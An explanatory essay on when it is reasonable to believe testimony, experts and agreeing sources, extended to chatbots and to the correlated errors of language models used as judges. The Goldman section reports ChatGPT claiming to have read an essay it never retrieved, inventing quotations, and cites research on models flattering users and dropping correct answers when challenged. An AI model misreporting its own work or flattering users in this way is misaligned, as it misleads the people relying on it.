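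His example is a report in *The Times* that the prime minister has decided to return to London early. An empiricist who wants to trace this to an observation can ask the editor, who says that someone telephoned from the prime minister's office. The empiricist must then ask who took the call and how that person knew it came from there. Every answer relies on further knowledge of people, places and customs, so the questions multiply and never end in pure observation. A sensible person who doubts the report tests it directly by ringing a friend in the prime minister's office, rather than tracing where it came from.

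Popper made an exception for history, where testing a claim always means going back to sources, so he would have sent the woman to the archive. But he would have told her to look for mistakes and inconsistencies, not for a document whose authority would settle the matter. If someone asked how he knew what he asserted, Popper wanted to reply that he did not know, that his assertion was a guess, and that the questioner could help by criticising it. He thought we have no criterion of truth, only criteria that may, with luck, let us recognise errors.

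But a person has to rely on something to find an error. The friend's statement that the prime minister is staying abroad counts against *The Times* only if the friend is well informed and the caller heard her correctly. Popper himself includes an ancient version of this objection in a footnote. The Greek philosopher Democritus imagined the intellect declaring that colours and tastes exist only by convention, and that in truth there are only atoms and empty space. The senses reply that "our overthrow will be your downfall," because the intellect takes its evidence from them.

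Popper could answer that the evidence against a claim is also open to criticism. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure for the time being, and they can drive them deeper later. Scientists likewise accept certain observation reports for now and test them further if someone raises a doubt. This describes careful work well, but the method succeeds only if the accepted reports are right more often than chance. Otherwise, experiments would eliminate good theories as readily as bad ones. Popper's method therefore also depends on the initial trust in the senses that Reid and Alston tried to defend, though it requires less of that trust and allows people to withdraw it.

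His approach has one clear advantage. If the council's minutes give 1932 and the plaque on the bridge gives 1931, the woman can tell that at least one of them is wrong without trusting either, as long as she can read and reason. To find out which is wrong, she has to trust one of them more than the other, or find a third source and trust that.

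## When is it reasonable to believe a source one cannot check?

The council's minutes and the plaque on the bridge are both testimony, which is what others tell us in speech or writing. The woman did not attend the opening, so she has to take somebody's word for the date. People take each other's word for much more than this. H. H. Price pointed out in his 1967 Gifford Lecture *Belief and Evidence (II)* that we have only testimony for how old we are and what year it is.

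Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from the testimony of others. Gelfert (2018) quotes this in *Testimony* and adds that most philosophers agree. They disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe what one hears.

### Earned trust and default trust

Hume thought we should believe reports to the extent that experience has shown reports of that kind to match the facts. On this view, testimony is evidence just as dark clouds are evidence of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls such views reductionist, because they reduce trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that those reasons cannot ultimately come from more testimony. This requirement easily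 explains why it is foolish to believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing counts against him.

Reid thought that God or nature has given people a disposition to tell the truth, a disposition to believe what they hear, and some sense of when not to trust a speaker. A hearer may therefore believe a speaker unless she has a reason for doubt, just as she may believe her eyes. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady revived this position in his book *Testimony* (1992). According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, he treated testimony as a source of knowledge in its own right, much like perception or memory.

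Coady's main objection to Hume is that we know how reliable testimony has been largely through other testimony. If I ask Bill to confirm what Alice told me, I have to know that Bill is reliable. If I ask Carly about Bill, I have to know that Carly is reliable, and so on until I either come back to Alice or run out of people. Nobody has time to check all of history, medicine and biology themselves. Price made a similar point about his own case. He had often asked strangers the way to the post office and found that they were right, but he had no way of checking his firm belief that the Roman emperor Septimius Severus died at York. He thought one person's observations could not support even the claim that one report in five is true.

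Elizabeth Fricker and others reply that a hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion, and does not need to know how reliable testimony is in general. If a friend says he has a new puppy, she can go and see it. After several such checks, she has a record of his accuracy that does not depend on anyone else's word. Fricker also thinks that "testimony" is too mixed a category to have one level of reliability, since most people are better informed about their own taste in music than about politics. In her view, a hearer should monitor each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence.

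This reply works well for examples involving friends and puppies, but less well for claims about Septimius Severus, because a reader's reasons for trusting a historian include what she has read or heard about how historians work. Coady's objection therefore keeps much of its force for claims the hearer cannot check, which are the claims for which she most needs testimony.

Fricker's requirement may also be too demanding. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Three-year-olds cannot assess their parents' reliability, and Fricker made an exception for young children. Some psychological evidence suggests that adults are not good at detecting false statements either, although some researchers dispute this.

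Trusting sources by default also causes problems in some cases. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English, and reads in it that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. He has no reason to doubt the report, but it would be rash to believe it. The example suggests that when we trust a stranger in the street, we rely on a good deal of background knowledge about human beings, such as roughly what they want, what they can see and how they use words.

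Price tried to avoid the dispute by treating trust as a policy. A policy is neither true nor false, so it needs no evidence, though there can be good reasons to adopt it. His reason was that first-hand experience is scarce. Someone who rejects all testimony will make fewer mistakes, but she will leave most of her questions unanswered. She could not even ask about the population of London if she had never heard of the city. Price admitted that the policy fails in a community of incorrigible liars. His argument has the same limit as Alston's practical defence of the senses, because it gives us no evidence that what people tell us is mostly true.

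### Choosing between experts

Both sides can agree that what a hearer learns about a speaker affects whether it is reasonable to believe him. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman gives the example of a driver resting in a parked car with her eyes closed, who hears someone describe the passing traffic. She may be entitled to believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is blindfolded. Default trust also doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other. Suppose one engineer tells the driver that an old bridge can carry lorries and another tells her it can't. She is not an engineer, so she has to decide which of them to believe without settling the question herself. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use.

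She could listen to the two engineers' arguments. She cannot assess many of their premises, which are about metal fatigue, but she may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first engineer knows more. But lawyers pay well for witnesses who give this impression, and an experienced debater or a well-coached witness can give it without knowing more.

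She could find out how many other engineers agree with each of them. But the count can mislead, because a guru's followers all agree with him, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Another engineer's agreement is further evidence only if that engineer would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

Credentials are a related kind of evidence, because a degree shows that qualified people once judged the holder competent. But credentials are only as reliable as the field that awards them. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

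She could also ask who is paying. A 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to pay for studies of their more promising drugs. Evidence about interests is often easy to get, but she cannot use it to choose between two experts who both have something to gain. An outsider will also find it hard to detect a bias that a whole field shares, for example because everyone in it competes for the same grants.

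Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that a novice can use them without understanding the subject, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can assess later. Few people could now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a patient who knows no medicine can tell whether a treatment worked. There are thousands of medicines to choose from, so a doctor who is repeatedly right is unlikely to have been guessing.

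Records like these are often unavailable. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses' past opinions. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* presents a more pessimistic view than Goldman's, questioning whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified opinion by judging the experts.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an archivist picks 100 of the council's dated records at random, checks each one against good independent evidence, and finds no errors. If a proportion e of all the records are wrong, the probability of finding none in the sample is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰. When e is 3 per cent, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.048. So if 3 per cent or more of the records were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3 per cent.

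The probability that the rate is below 3 per cent also depends on how likely a higher rate seemed before the check, so it need not be 95 per cent. The limit falls slowly as the archivist checks more. She would need about 1,000 checks without an error to bring it down to 0.3 per cent, and a single error among the first hundred would have raised it to about 4.7 per cent.

The formula does not include the total number of records. This matters for Price's argument because he compared the few reports he had checked with the enormous number he believed. A hundred randomly chosen checks can tell us a lot about a million claims, but Price's checks were not random. He could confirm where the post office was because he was standing in the town, but he had no similar way to confirm the death of an emperor.

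A local historian could have an excellent record and still be unreliable about things nobody can check. Suppose she is wrong in 1 per cent of her claims about public events, which readers can look up, and in 30 per cent of her claims about private conversations, which nobody can look up. A reader who checks 100 claims about public events has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no errors. He may then conclude that she is wrong less than 3 per cent of the time, which is true only of her claims about public events.

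He needs a reason to think that whatever makes the historian right about public events also makes her right about private ones, and more checks of the same kind would not give him one. Astronomers use the same calculations to date a prehistoric eclipse as to predict next year's, so their successful predictions support their prehistoric dates. A doctor whose treatments work can't offer a similar link between her medical knowledge and her opinions about life after death.

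### Can a chatbot's output be true?

The woman's first source for the date was a language model. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) says that such systems are often replacing search engines, and that people also use them for personal and specialised advice. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject describes the basic form of testimony as a speaker saying, telling or asserting something. It is not obvious that a chatbot does any of these.

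Some philosophers doubt that its output even means anything. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Stone and Stojnić present the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbot output is meaningful.
2. Output is meaningful only if whatever produced it intended to communicate something.
3. Chatbots have no intentions of this kind.

The second claim comes from an influential tradition started by the British philosopher H. P. Grice, who explained the meaning of words through what speakers intend their audience to recognise. Stone and Stojnić support the third by pointing out that developers train chatbots to produce text that scores well on a model of what human raters prefer. Nothing ensures that a high score goes to text expressing any particular proposition. Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, conclude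 that the output seems meaningful only because readers cannot help interpreting it.

Stone and Stojnić give up the second claim instead. In their example, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means Mary, at six o'clock. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch has stopped. If the nurse gives Jane the medicine at the wrong time, she has followed the instructions he gave, though not the ones he had in mind. So words can have a public meaning that differs from the speaker's intention. This is convincing, but because the doctor did intend to tell the nurse something, the example does not show that words can have a meaning when nobody intended anything. A follower of Grice could accept the example and still deny that they can.

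Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give the reader a larger role. They say that a model draws on text by people who had contact with the world, and that the user interprets the model's output as a proposition. They count the output as a hallucination if it expresses something that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable human sources. A hallucination can therefore be true by luck. An output can also be false without being a hallucination, as when a model gives the mason's wrong year because every guidebook had copied it from the plaque.

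As with the rival definitions of truth, the woman does not need to settle this dispute before she looks up when the bridge opened.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, writes that AI systems can neither lie nor "make truthful claims", because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. He also says that their statements are often false, so he cannot mean that truth and falsehood do not apply to them. He seems to mean that AI systems cannot be honest or dishonest. He would instead hold the companies that deploy them responsible. That is reasonable for accountability, but it gives the woman little reason to believe the date. The designers of a station display arranged for its departure times to match the timetable, but no engineer at an AI company made a similar arrangement for the bridge's date.

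### Trusting a speaker or reading an instrument

Even if the output is true, producing a true sentence is not the same as telling somebody something. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that current language models cannot assert anything. In outline:

1. A cooperative speaker cares about getting things right for the listener, which is a form of respect.
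2. When people respect us in a shared project, we owe them respect in return. Otherwise we are taking advantage of them.
3. We do not owe current language models this respect.
4. So they do not have it for us, and they are not cooperative speakers.
5. To assert something, in the central sense, one must be able to pass on knowledge through this kind of cooperation.
6. So current language models cannot make assertions.

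Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller had asked why an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, but not when a computer produces the same words and passengers learn the same thing. Almotahari can answer that passengers learn it differently from the computer, perhaps as they would learn the time from a reliable clock. His argument is weakest at step 3, because anyone who suspects that a language model does care about getting things right will also doubt that we owe it nothing. But the loudspeaker example shows that it may not matter to a listener whether an announcement is an assertion. Passengers can reasonably believe either announcement because the airport makes sure its announcements match its flights.

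People behave as if chatbots were speakers. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) observes that users argue with chatbots, as nobody does with a thermometer, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive. He concludes that users treat chatbots as informants, and that it is inconsistent to do so on most subjects while dismissing everything chatbots output about their own inner states. He presents these observations as a recognisable pattern, not as formal social science. They also describe only how people treat chatbots, and people may be wrong to treat them this way.

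Other philosophers think neither category fits. Freiman (2023) argues that beliefs people get from conversational AI differ from instrument-based beliefs, because reading an instrument means interpreting a sign, while a chatbot answers in ordinary language. He does not think they are based on testimony either. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, also finds problems with calling them instrument-based and proposes a new classification.

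The label matters less than whether the usual reasons for trust still apply. Reid relied on a natural human disposition to tell the truth, and Price assumed a community with some honesty in it. Neither reason applies directly to a system that developers trained to produce text that raters like. In this respect its output resembles the aliens' notebook, which looks like English but comes from a source the reader knows little about. The comparison is somewhat too harsh, though, because the model learned from text written by people, much of it accurate.

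The reasons for trusting instruments also apply only partly to chatbots. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) compares a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. The owner soon learns from experience how far to trust the machine, because it makes the same kind of prediction every time. A chatbot answers questions about bridges, medicines and tax law, and may be reliable on one subject but not another. Whether the chatbot is a speaker or an instrument, the woman still needs something like what Hume required, a good record on questions of the kind she is asking.

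### Goldman's evidence applied to a chatbot

Fluent argument is weaker evidence from a chatbot than from an engineer. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation with ChatGPT about which essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić analyse it in detail. ChatGPT produced praise for one essay's "unflinching emotional clarity", although the system had not retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, the response was that it was reading "every word", and it included quotations that she had never written. Detailed discussion and quotation are good evidence that a person has read an essay, but a chatbot can produce both without having opened the file.

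She can still use an argument she can follow. If a chatbot produces a short proof and she can check each step, it doesn't matter where the proof came from. The same is true if the chatbot cites a page of the council's minutes, because once she has read that page, she is relying on the minutes rather than on the chatbot.

Agreement between chatbots is easy to overrate, because different models may have learned the same mistake from the same text. Credentials are also easy to overrate when the source is a language model. When someone passes a medical examination, we assume that she can also do many things it did not test, because long experience of human doctors has shown that people who pass usually can. A language model with the same score may not be able to do those things.

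Training can distort a chatbot's output much as the interests Goldman warns about, such as protecting a salary, can distort what a person says. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots praise work more highly when the user is invested in it and often abandon correct answers when the user challenges them. The people who rate answers for training contribute to this, because non-experts often prefer a convincing answer that supports their mistake to one that corrects it. The company behind the chatbot also has an interest in keeping its users satisfied.

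The remaining ground for believing a chatbot is its track record. The journalist Ezra Klein reported that GPT-5 found almost a dozen holiday camps for his children, that all of them were real, and that he enrolled the children in one. This is evidence of how well GPT-5 finds camps, which he could check. It is much weaker evidence about claims he could not have checked, for the same reason that the historian's accuracy about public events is weak evidence of accuracy about private conversations. Users also tend to overestimate a chatbot's accuracy from their own experience, because they count the errors they miss as correct answers. And if the company replaces the model with a new version, part of the old record may no longer apply.

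General caution does not make up for a source's poor record. Suppose that 90 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right. A user who accepts them all ends up with ten false beliefs. If she rejects ten answers at random, she should expect to reject nine true ones and one false one, leaving her with nine false beliefs. Doubt helps only if she mostly doubts the wrong answers, so she needs some sign that distinguishes them from the right ones. An explanation is an unreliable sign. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites evidence that an apparent explanation can make people trust an AI system's output even when the content of the explanation is random.

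## Can agreement among sources show that they are right?

The woman can't check the track record of every source she uses, but she can consult several of them. If a retired engineer, a guidebook and a second chatbot all give 1932 as the year the bridge opened, she will probably become more confident. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why that added confidence may be justified, even if she has little reason to trust any one of them.

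### Lewis's witnesses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes Lewis's example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Witnesses who tell the truth will agree. A false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so two false witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one. If the stories match, the best explanation is usually that they are true.

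Suppose the bridge opened in one of 100 years, all equally likely, and the woman asks two elderly residents with poor memories. Each names the right year 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to name any of the other 99. If one resident says 1932, the probability that the bridge opened in 1932 is only 30 per cent. If both say 1932 without having influenced each other, the probability of their doing so is

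- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, if the bridge opened in 1932;
- (0.7 ÷ 99)² ≈ 0.00005, if it opened in any other particular year.

There are 99 other years, so the odds in favour of 1932 are 0.09 to about 0.005, or roughly 18 to 1. The witnesses' agreement makes 1932 about 95 per cent probable, even though each of them is usually wrong.

The argument is strong here because wrong answers are scattered over 99 years. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so agreement is weaker evidence. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, two witnesses who are each right 70 per cent of the time are right about 84 per cent of the time when they agree.

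Wrong answers can also cluster. Suppose the plaque on the bridge gives 1931 by mistake, and half of the residents' wrong answers come from the plaque. Each resident then says 1931 with probability 0.35. Even if neither copies the other, both say 1931 with probability 0.12, which is more than the 0.09 probability that both give the right year. Olsson and Shogenji (2004) concluded in *Can we trust our memories?* that the strong connection Lewis needed between agreement and truth depends on the Principle of Indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable when nothing favours one over another.

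### Witnesses with no credibility of their own

Lewis thought that agreement can strengthen the credibility reports already have, but cannot create it. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will establish that they are telling the truth, even if no single report deserves any trust.

Suppose the two residents each draw a year out of a hat. The probability that both draw 1932 is one in 10,000, so it would be a striking coincidence. But it would be just as striking whatever year the bridge opened, and so it is no evidence about the date. The philosopher Erik Olsson proved the general result in 2002, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a sketch of the proof:

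1. A report is worthless by itself if the source is as likely to make it when it is false as when it is true.
2. Two sources are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one source reported tells us nothing more about what the other will report. The probability of both reports is then the product of their separate probabilities.
3. If both reports are worthless, this product is the same whether the claim is true or false.
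4. By Bayes' theorem, the two reports together therefore leave the probability of the claim where it was.

Two agreeing reports raise the probability of a claim more than either does alone if each report is even slightly more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one report doesn't help predict the other.

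Michael Huemer gave a similar argument in 1997 but later rejected it because he no longer accepted the standard definitions of independence and of a worthless report. Under his new definitions, agreement between individually worthless reports can raise the probability of a claim. He showed that this can happen, but not that it follows from the witnesses' independence.

Roche defends BonJour's side better in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. He points out that coherentists deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, but don't have to deny that individual sources have some credibility. A coherentist can therefore accept the proof, but then has to say where that credibility comes from, which is the difficulty Reid and Alston faced with the senses.

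### Reports that fit together

Sources often support each other without saying the same thing. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) gives an example in which one dubious witness says that John was at the scene of a robbery, another that he has a gun, and another that he moved a large sum into his bank account soon afterwards. The reports fit together so well that most people would suspect John. If the sources are independent and equally reliable, is a more coherent set of reports always more likely to be true?

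To answer this, we need a way to measure coherence. One measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one of them is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the same probability by the product of the claims' separate probabilities. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both accuse Steve, the first measure gives 1 and Shogenji's gives 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10. If both say only that Steve, Martin or David did it, the first measure still gives 1, but Shogenji's falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.09, or about 3.3. Olsson suggests that the first measures how much the witnesses agree, while Shogenji's is closer to measuring how striking their agreement is.

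In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) showed that no measure of coherence will give the hoped-for result. They compared two sets of three claims. In the table, a good source is a tenth as likely to report a claim when it is false as when it is true, and a poor source is half as likely.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reports: all three claims true | 5% | 5% |
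| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| After good sources report all three: all true | 61% | 65% |
| After poor sources report all three: all true | 17% | 15% |

The 61 per cent comes from multiplying the probability of each possibility by 0.1 for every false claim in it, because a source would have to be wrong about each one. The probability that all of set A is true is then 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.001). Good sources seldom make two mistakes, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in set A. Poor sources often make two mistakes, which counts against set B, because two of its claims were probably false to begin with.

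If a measure ranks set A as more coherent, then with good sources the more coherent set is less likely to be true. If it ranks set B higher, the same thing happens with poor sources. Olsson later proved a different version for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Any measure whose score depends on how probable their claim was beforehand will sometimes give the higher score to the case in which they are less likely to be right.

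Both results assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, and not on who made them. Bovens and Hartmann thought the weakest assumption was that any two sets of claims can be ranked by coherence. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2007) describes several other ways to resist the results. Even if the proofs are correct, they rule out only a measure that never fails. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually more probable for almost all the established measures. Coherence therefore seems to be a fallible criterion of the kind Rescher described, and it works only if the sources already have some credibility.

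### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A source's credibility usually comes from its track record, and compiling a track record requires knowing some of the right answers. When those are unknown, the sources' agreement with each other can sometimes be used instead. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene developed a method for doing this when several doctors record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows which answer is right.

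The idea is easiest to see with three sources that answer the same long list of yes/no questions. Suppose their errors are conditionally independent, and that each source is as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no. Call their accuracies a, b and c. As with Roxanne's gauge and dipstick, the first two sources agree with probability

P(ab) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

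2P(ab) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The quantity 2a − 1 shows how much better than guessing a source is. It is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a coin. Now suppose that the first and second sources agree on 74 per cent of the questions, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. Then:

- (2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.48
- (2a − 1)(2c − 1) = 0.32
- (2b − 1)(2c − 1) = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the last gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64. If 2a − 1 is 0.8, then a is 0.9, and the other equations give b = 0.8 and c = 0.7. We now know how accurate each source is without having looked up any answers. Dawid and Skene's full method also handles questions with more than two answers, and sources that make some kinds of mistake more often than other kinds. It estimates the right answers, uses them to estimate each source's error rates, uses those to improve the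 answers, and repeats until the estimates settle.

However, 0.64 is also the square of −0.8. If 2a − 1 is −0.8, the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. As with the backwards gauge and the upside-down dipstick, the agreement rates are the same in both cases, and asking more questions would not show which case is true. We have to assume that at least one source does better than chance, and the equations then imply that the other two do too. This assumption is a form of Lewis's requirement of initial credibility.

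The assumption of independence is more dangerous, because people have less reason to be confident in it. Suppose the first source is right 90 per cent of the time, and the second and third are copies of each other that are right 70 per cent of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the first source on 66 per cent of the questions. The formula then gives

(2a − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 ÷ 1, so 2a − 1 = 0.32 and a = 0.66.

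The method gives both copies an accuracy of 1.0, although they are the two worse sources, and it rates the best source lowest.

A fourth source can expose the copies. Four sources give six agreement rates but have only four accuracies to explain them, so there may be no accuracies that fit all six rates. If all four sources are conditionally independent, we can split them into two pairs and multiply the pairs' values of 2P − 1, and the product will be the same however we split them. Suppose the fourth source has accuracy 0.8 and copies nobody. Pairing each copy with one of the other sources gives 0.32 × 0.24 = 0.077, but pairing the copies with each other gives 1 × 0.48 = 0.48. The mismatch shows that the sources are not all conditionally independent.

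Even this check would miss an error that all the sources inherited. If several guidebooks copy their answers from one old town history, and each makes its own random copying mistakes, those mistakes are independent and the agreement rates fit the formula. But the "accuracy" it gives is how faithfully each guidebook copied the history. The agreement rates would be the same even if the history were wrong about a quarter of the questions.

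### Asking one model many times

The simplest way to apply these ideas to a chatbot is to ask it the same question again. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the program usually picks among them at random, so the answer can change between attempts. If the woman asks ten times and gets six different years, at least five of those years are wrong, so she has good reason to distrust them all.

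Counting different answers is harder when they are sentences, because "It opened in 1932" and "1932 was the opening year" differ in wording but not in meaning. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method for this called semantic entropy. They sampled several answers to a question and used a language model to group answers that entailed one another. They then measured how spread out the answers were by calculating the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The entropy is 0 when ten answers all mean the same thing, and about 1.28 when they fall into groups of four, three, two and one. In the team's tests, high entropy predicted wrong answers better than the earlier methods they compared it with.

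Farquhar and his colleagues claimed only to detect arbitrary answers, which change when nothing relevant has changed. If a model has learned the year on the faulty plaque from dozens of web pages, it may output 1931 all ten times, and the entropy will be 0. Its answers agree because they all come from the same training, much as a thermometer gives the same reading each time someone puts it into the same tub.

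Taking the most common answer has the same limit. Suppose a model answers a particular yes/no question correctly with probability 0.6. The majority of three attempts is right with probability 0.65, and the majority of eleven with probability 0.75. If the model is right with probability only 0.4, these figures are 0.35 and 0.25. More attempts make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, so voting helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. Inconsistent answers are therefore stronger evidence that a model is wrong than consistent answers are that it is right.

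### Errors that different models share

Asking models from different companies seems more promising, because a mistake peculiar to one of them should not appear in the others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing records of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One set covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other 349 models and about 12,000 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 60 per cent in the set of 71 models, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. In the set of 349 models, it was 42 per cent, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

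Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and design.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is tempting, models with nothing else in common may still choose it, as the two residents both chose the year on the plaque. Whatever the cause, agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same mistakes.

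Accuracy complicates such comparisons, because two very accurate models will agree most of the time whether or not their errors are related. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that allows for this. It subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, then divides the result by the largest value it could have. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes/no questions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 91 per cent, they score (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option.

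Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike among the more capable models. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The researchers studied only multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes the trend.

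Later work found the same pattern in much stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with a known right choice. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

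Suppose two models each answer 92 per cent of yes/no questions correctly, and they agree on an answer. If their errors were independent, that answer would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. That is still better than the 8 per cent error rate of one model alone, but a user who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of error almost sevenfold.

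Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of independent sources, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three models above, this is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. Ten sets of judgments from five small, freely downloadable models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent sources. These figures measure the statistical information in the votes and do not predict how often the majority is right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss. Its nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

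In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, choosing models from different companies did not do much to reduce shared errors. Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading and small models was far lower (0.07), but independent sources are useful only if they are also accurate enough, and the small models were much less accurate. A vote among six leading models and five small ones was right in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with 93.3 per cent for a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok.

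People's errors are correlated too, because they read the same newspapers and learn from the same teachers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The human figures come from a different study, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

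When sources make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single source. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes did not show which one. A user without an answer key would not know which model was best either, so a vote may still be a reasonable choice.

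Something close to the example of the copies also happens in practice. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes 17 models that answer questions about pictures, five of them from one family. Voting was 86.7 per cent accurate overall, compared with 86.3 per cent for the best model. But on some questions, models from the same family shared a mistake and outvoted the best model's correct answer.

Voting among models cannot produce a right answer that none of them gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small free ones. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3 per cent, so measuring pairs can understate how often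 a whole group fails together. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 per cent. The answer key may also have been wrong on a few of the 17, in which case some of the models were right.

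## How are the factual claims of AI systems checked?

Researchers can count a model's mistakes only if they already know the right answers. For most tests, someone has written a reference answer to each question, which the test treats as correct. AI researchers often call this answer the "ground truth". A grader, either a person or a program, then decides whether the model's answer matches it. Suppose a test asks when the woman's bridge opened, and the question's writer took the reference answer, 1931, from the plaque. A model that answers 1932 gets no credit, even if the bridge opened in 1932.

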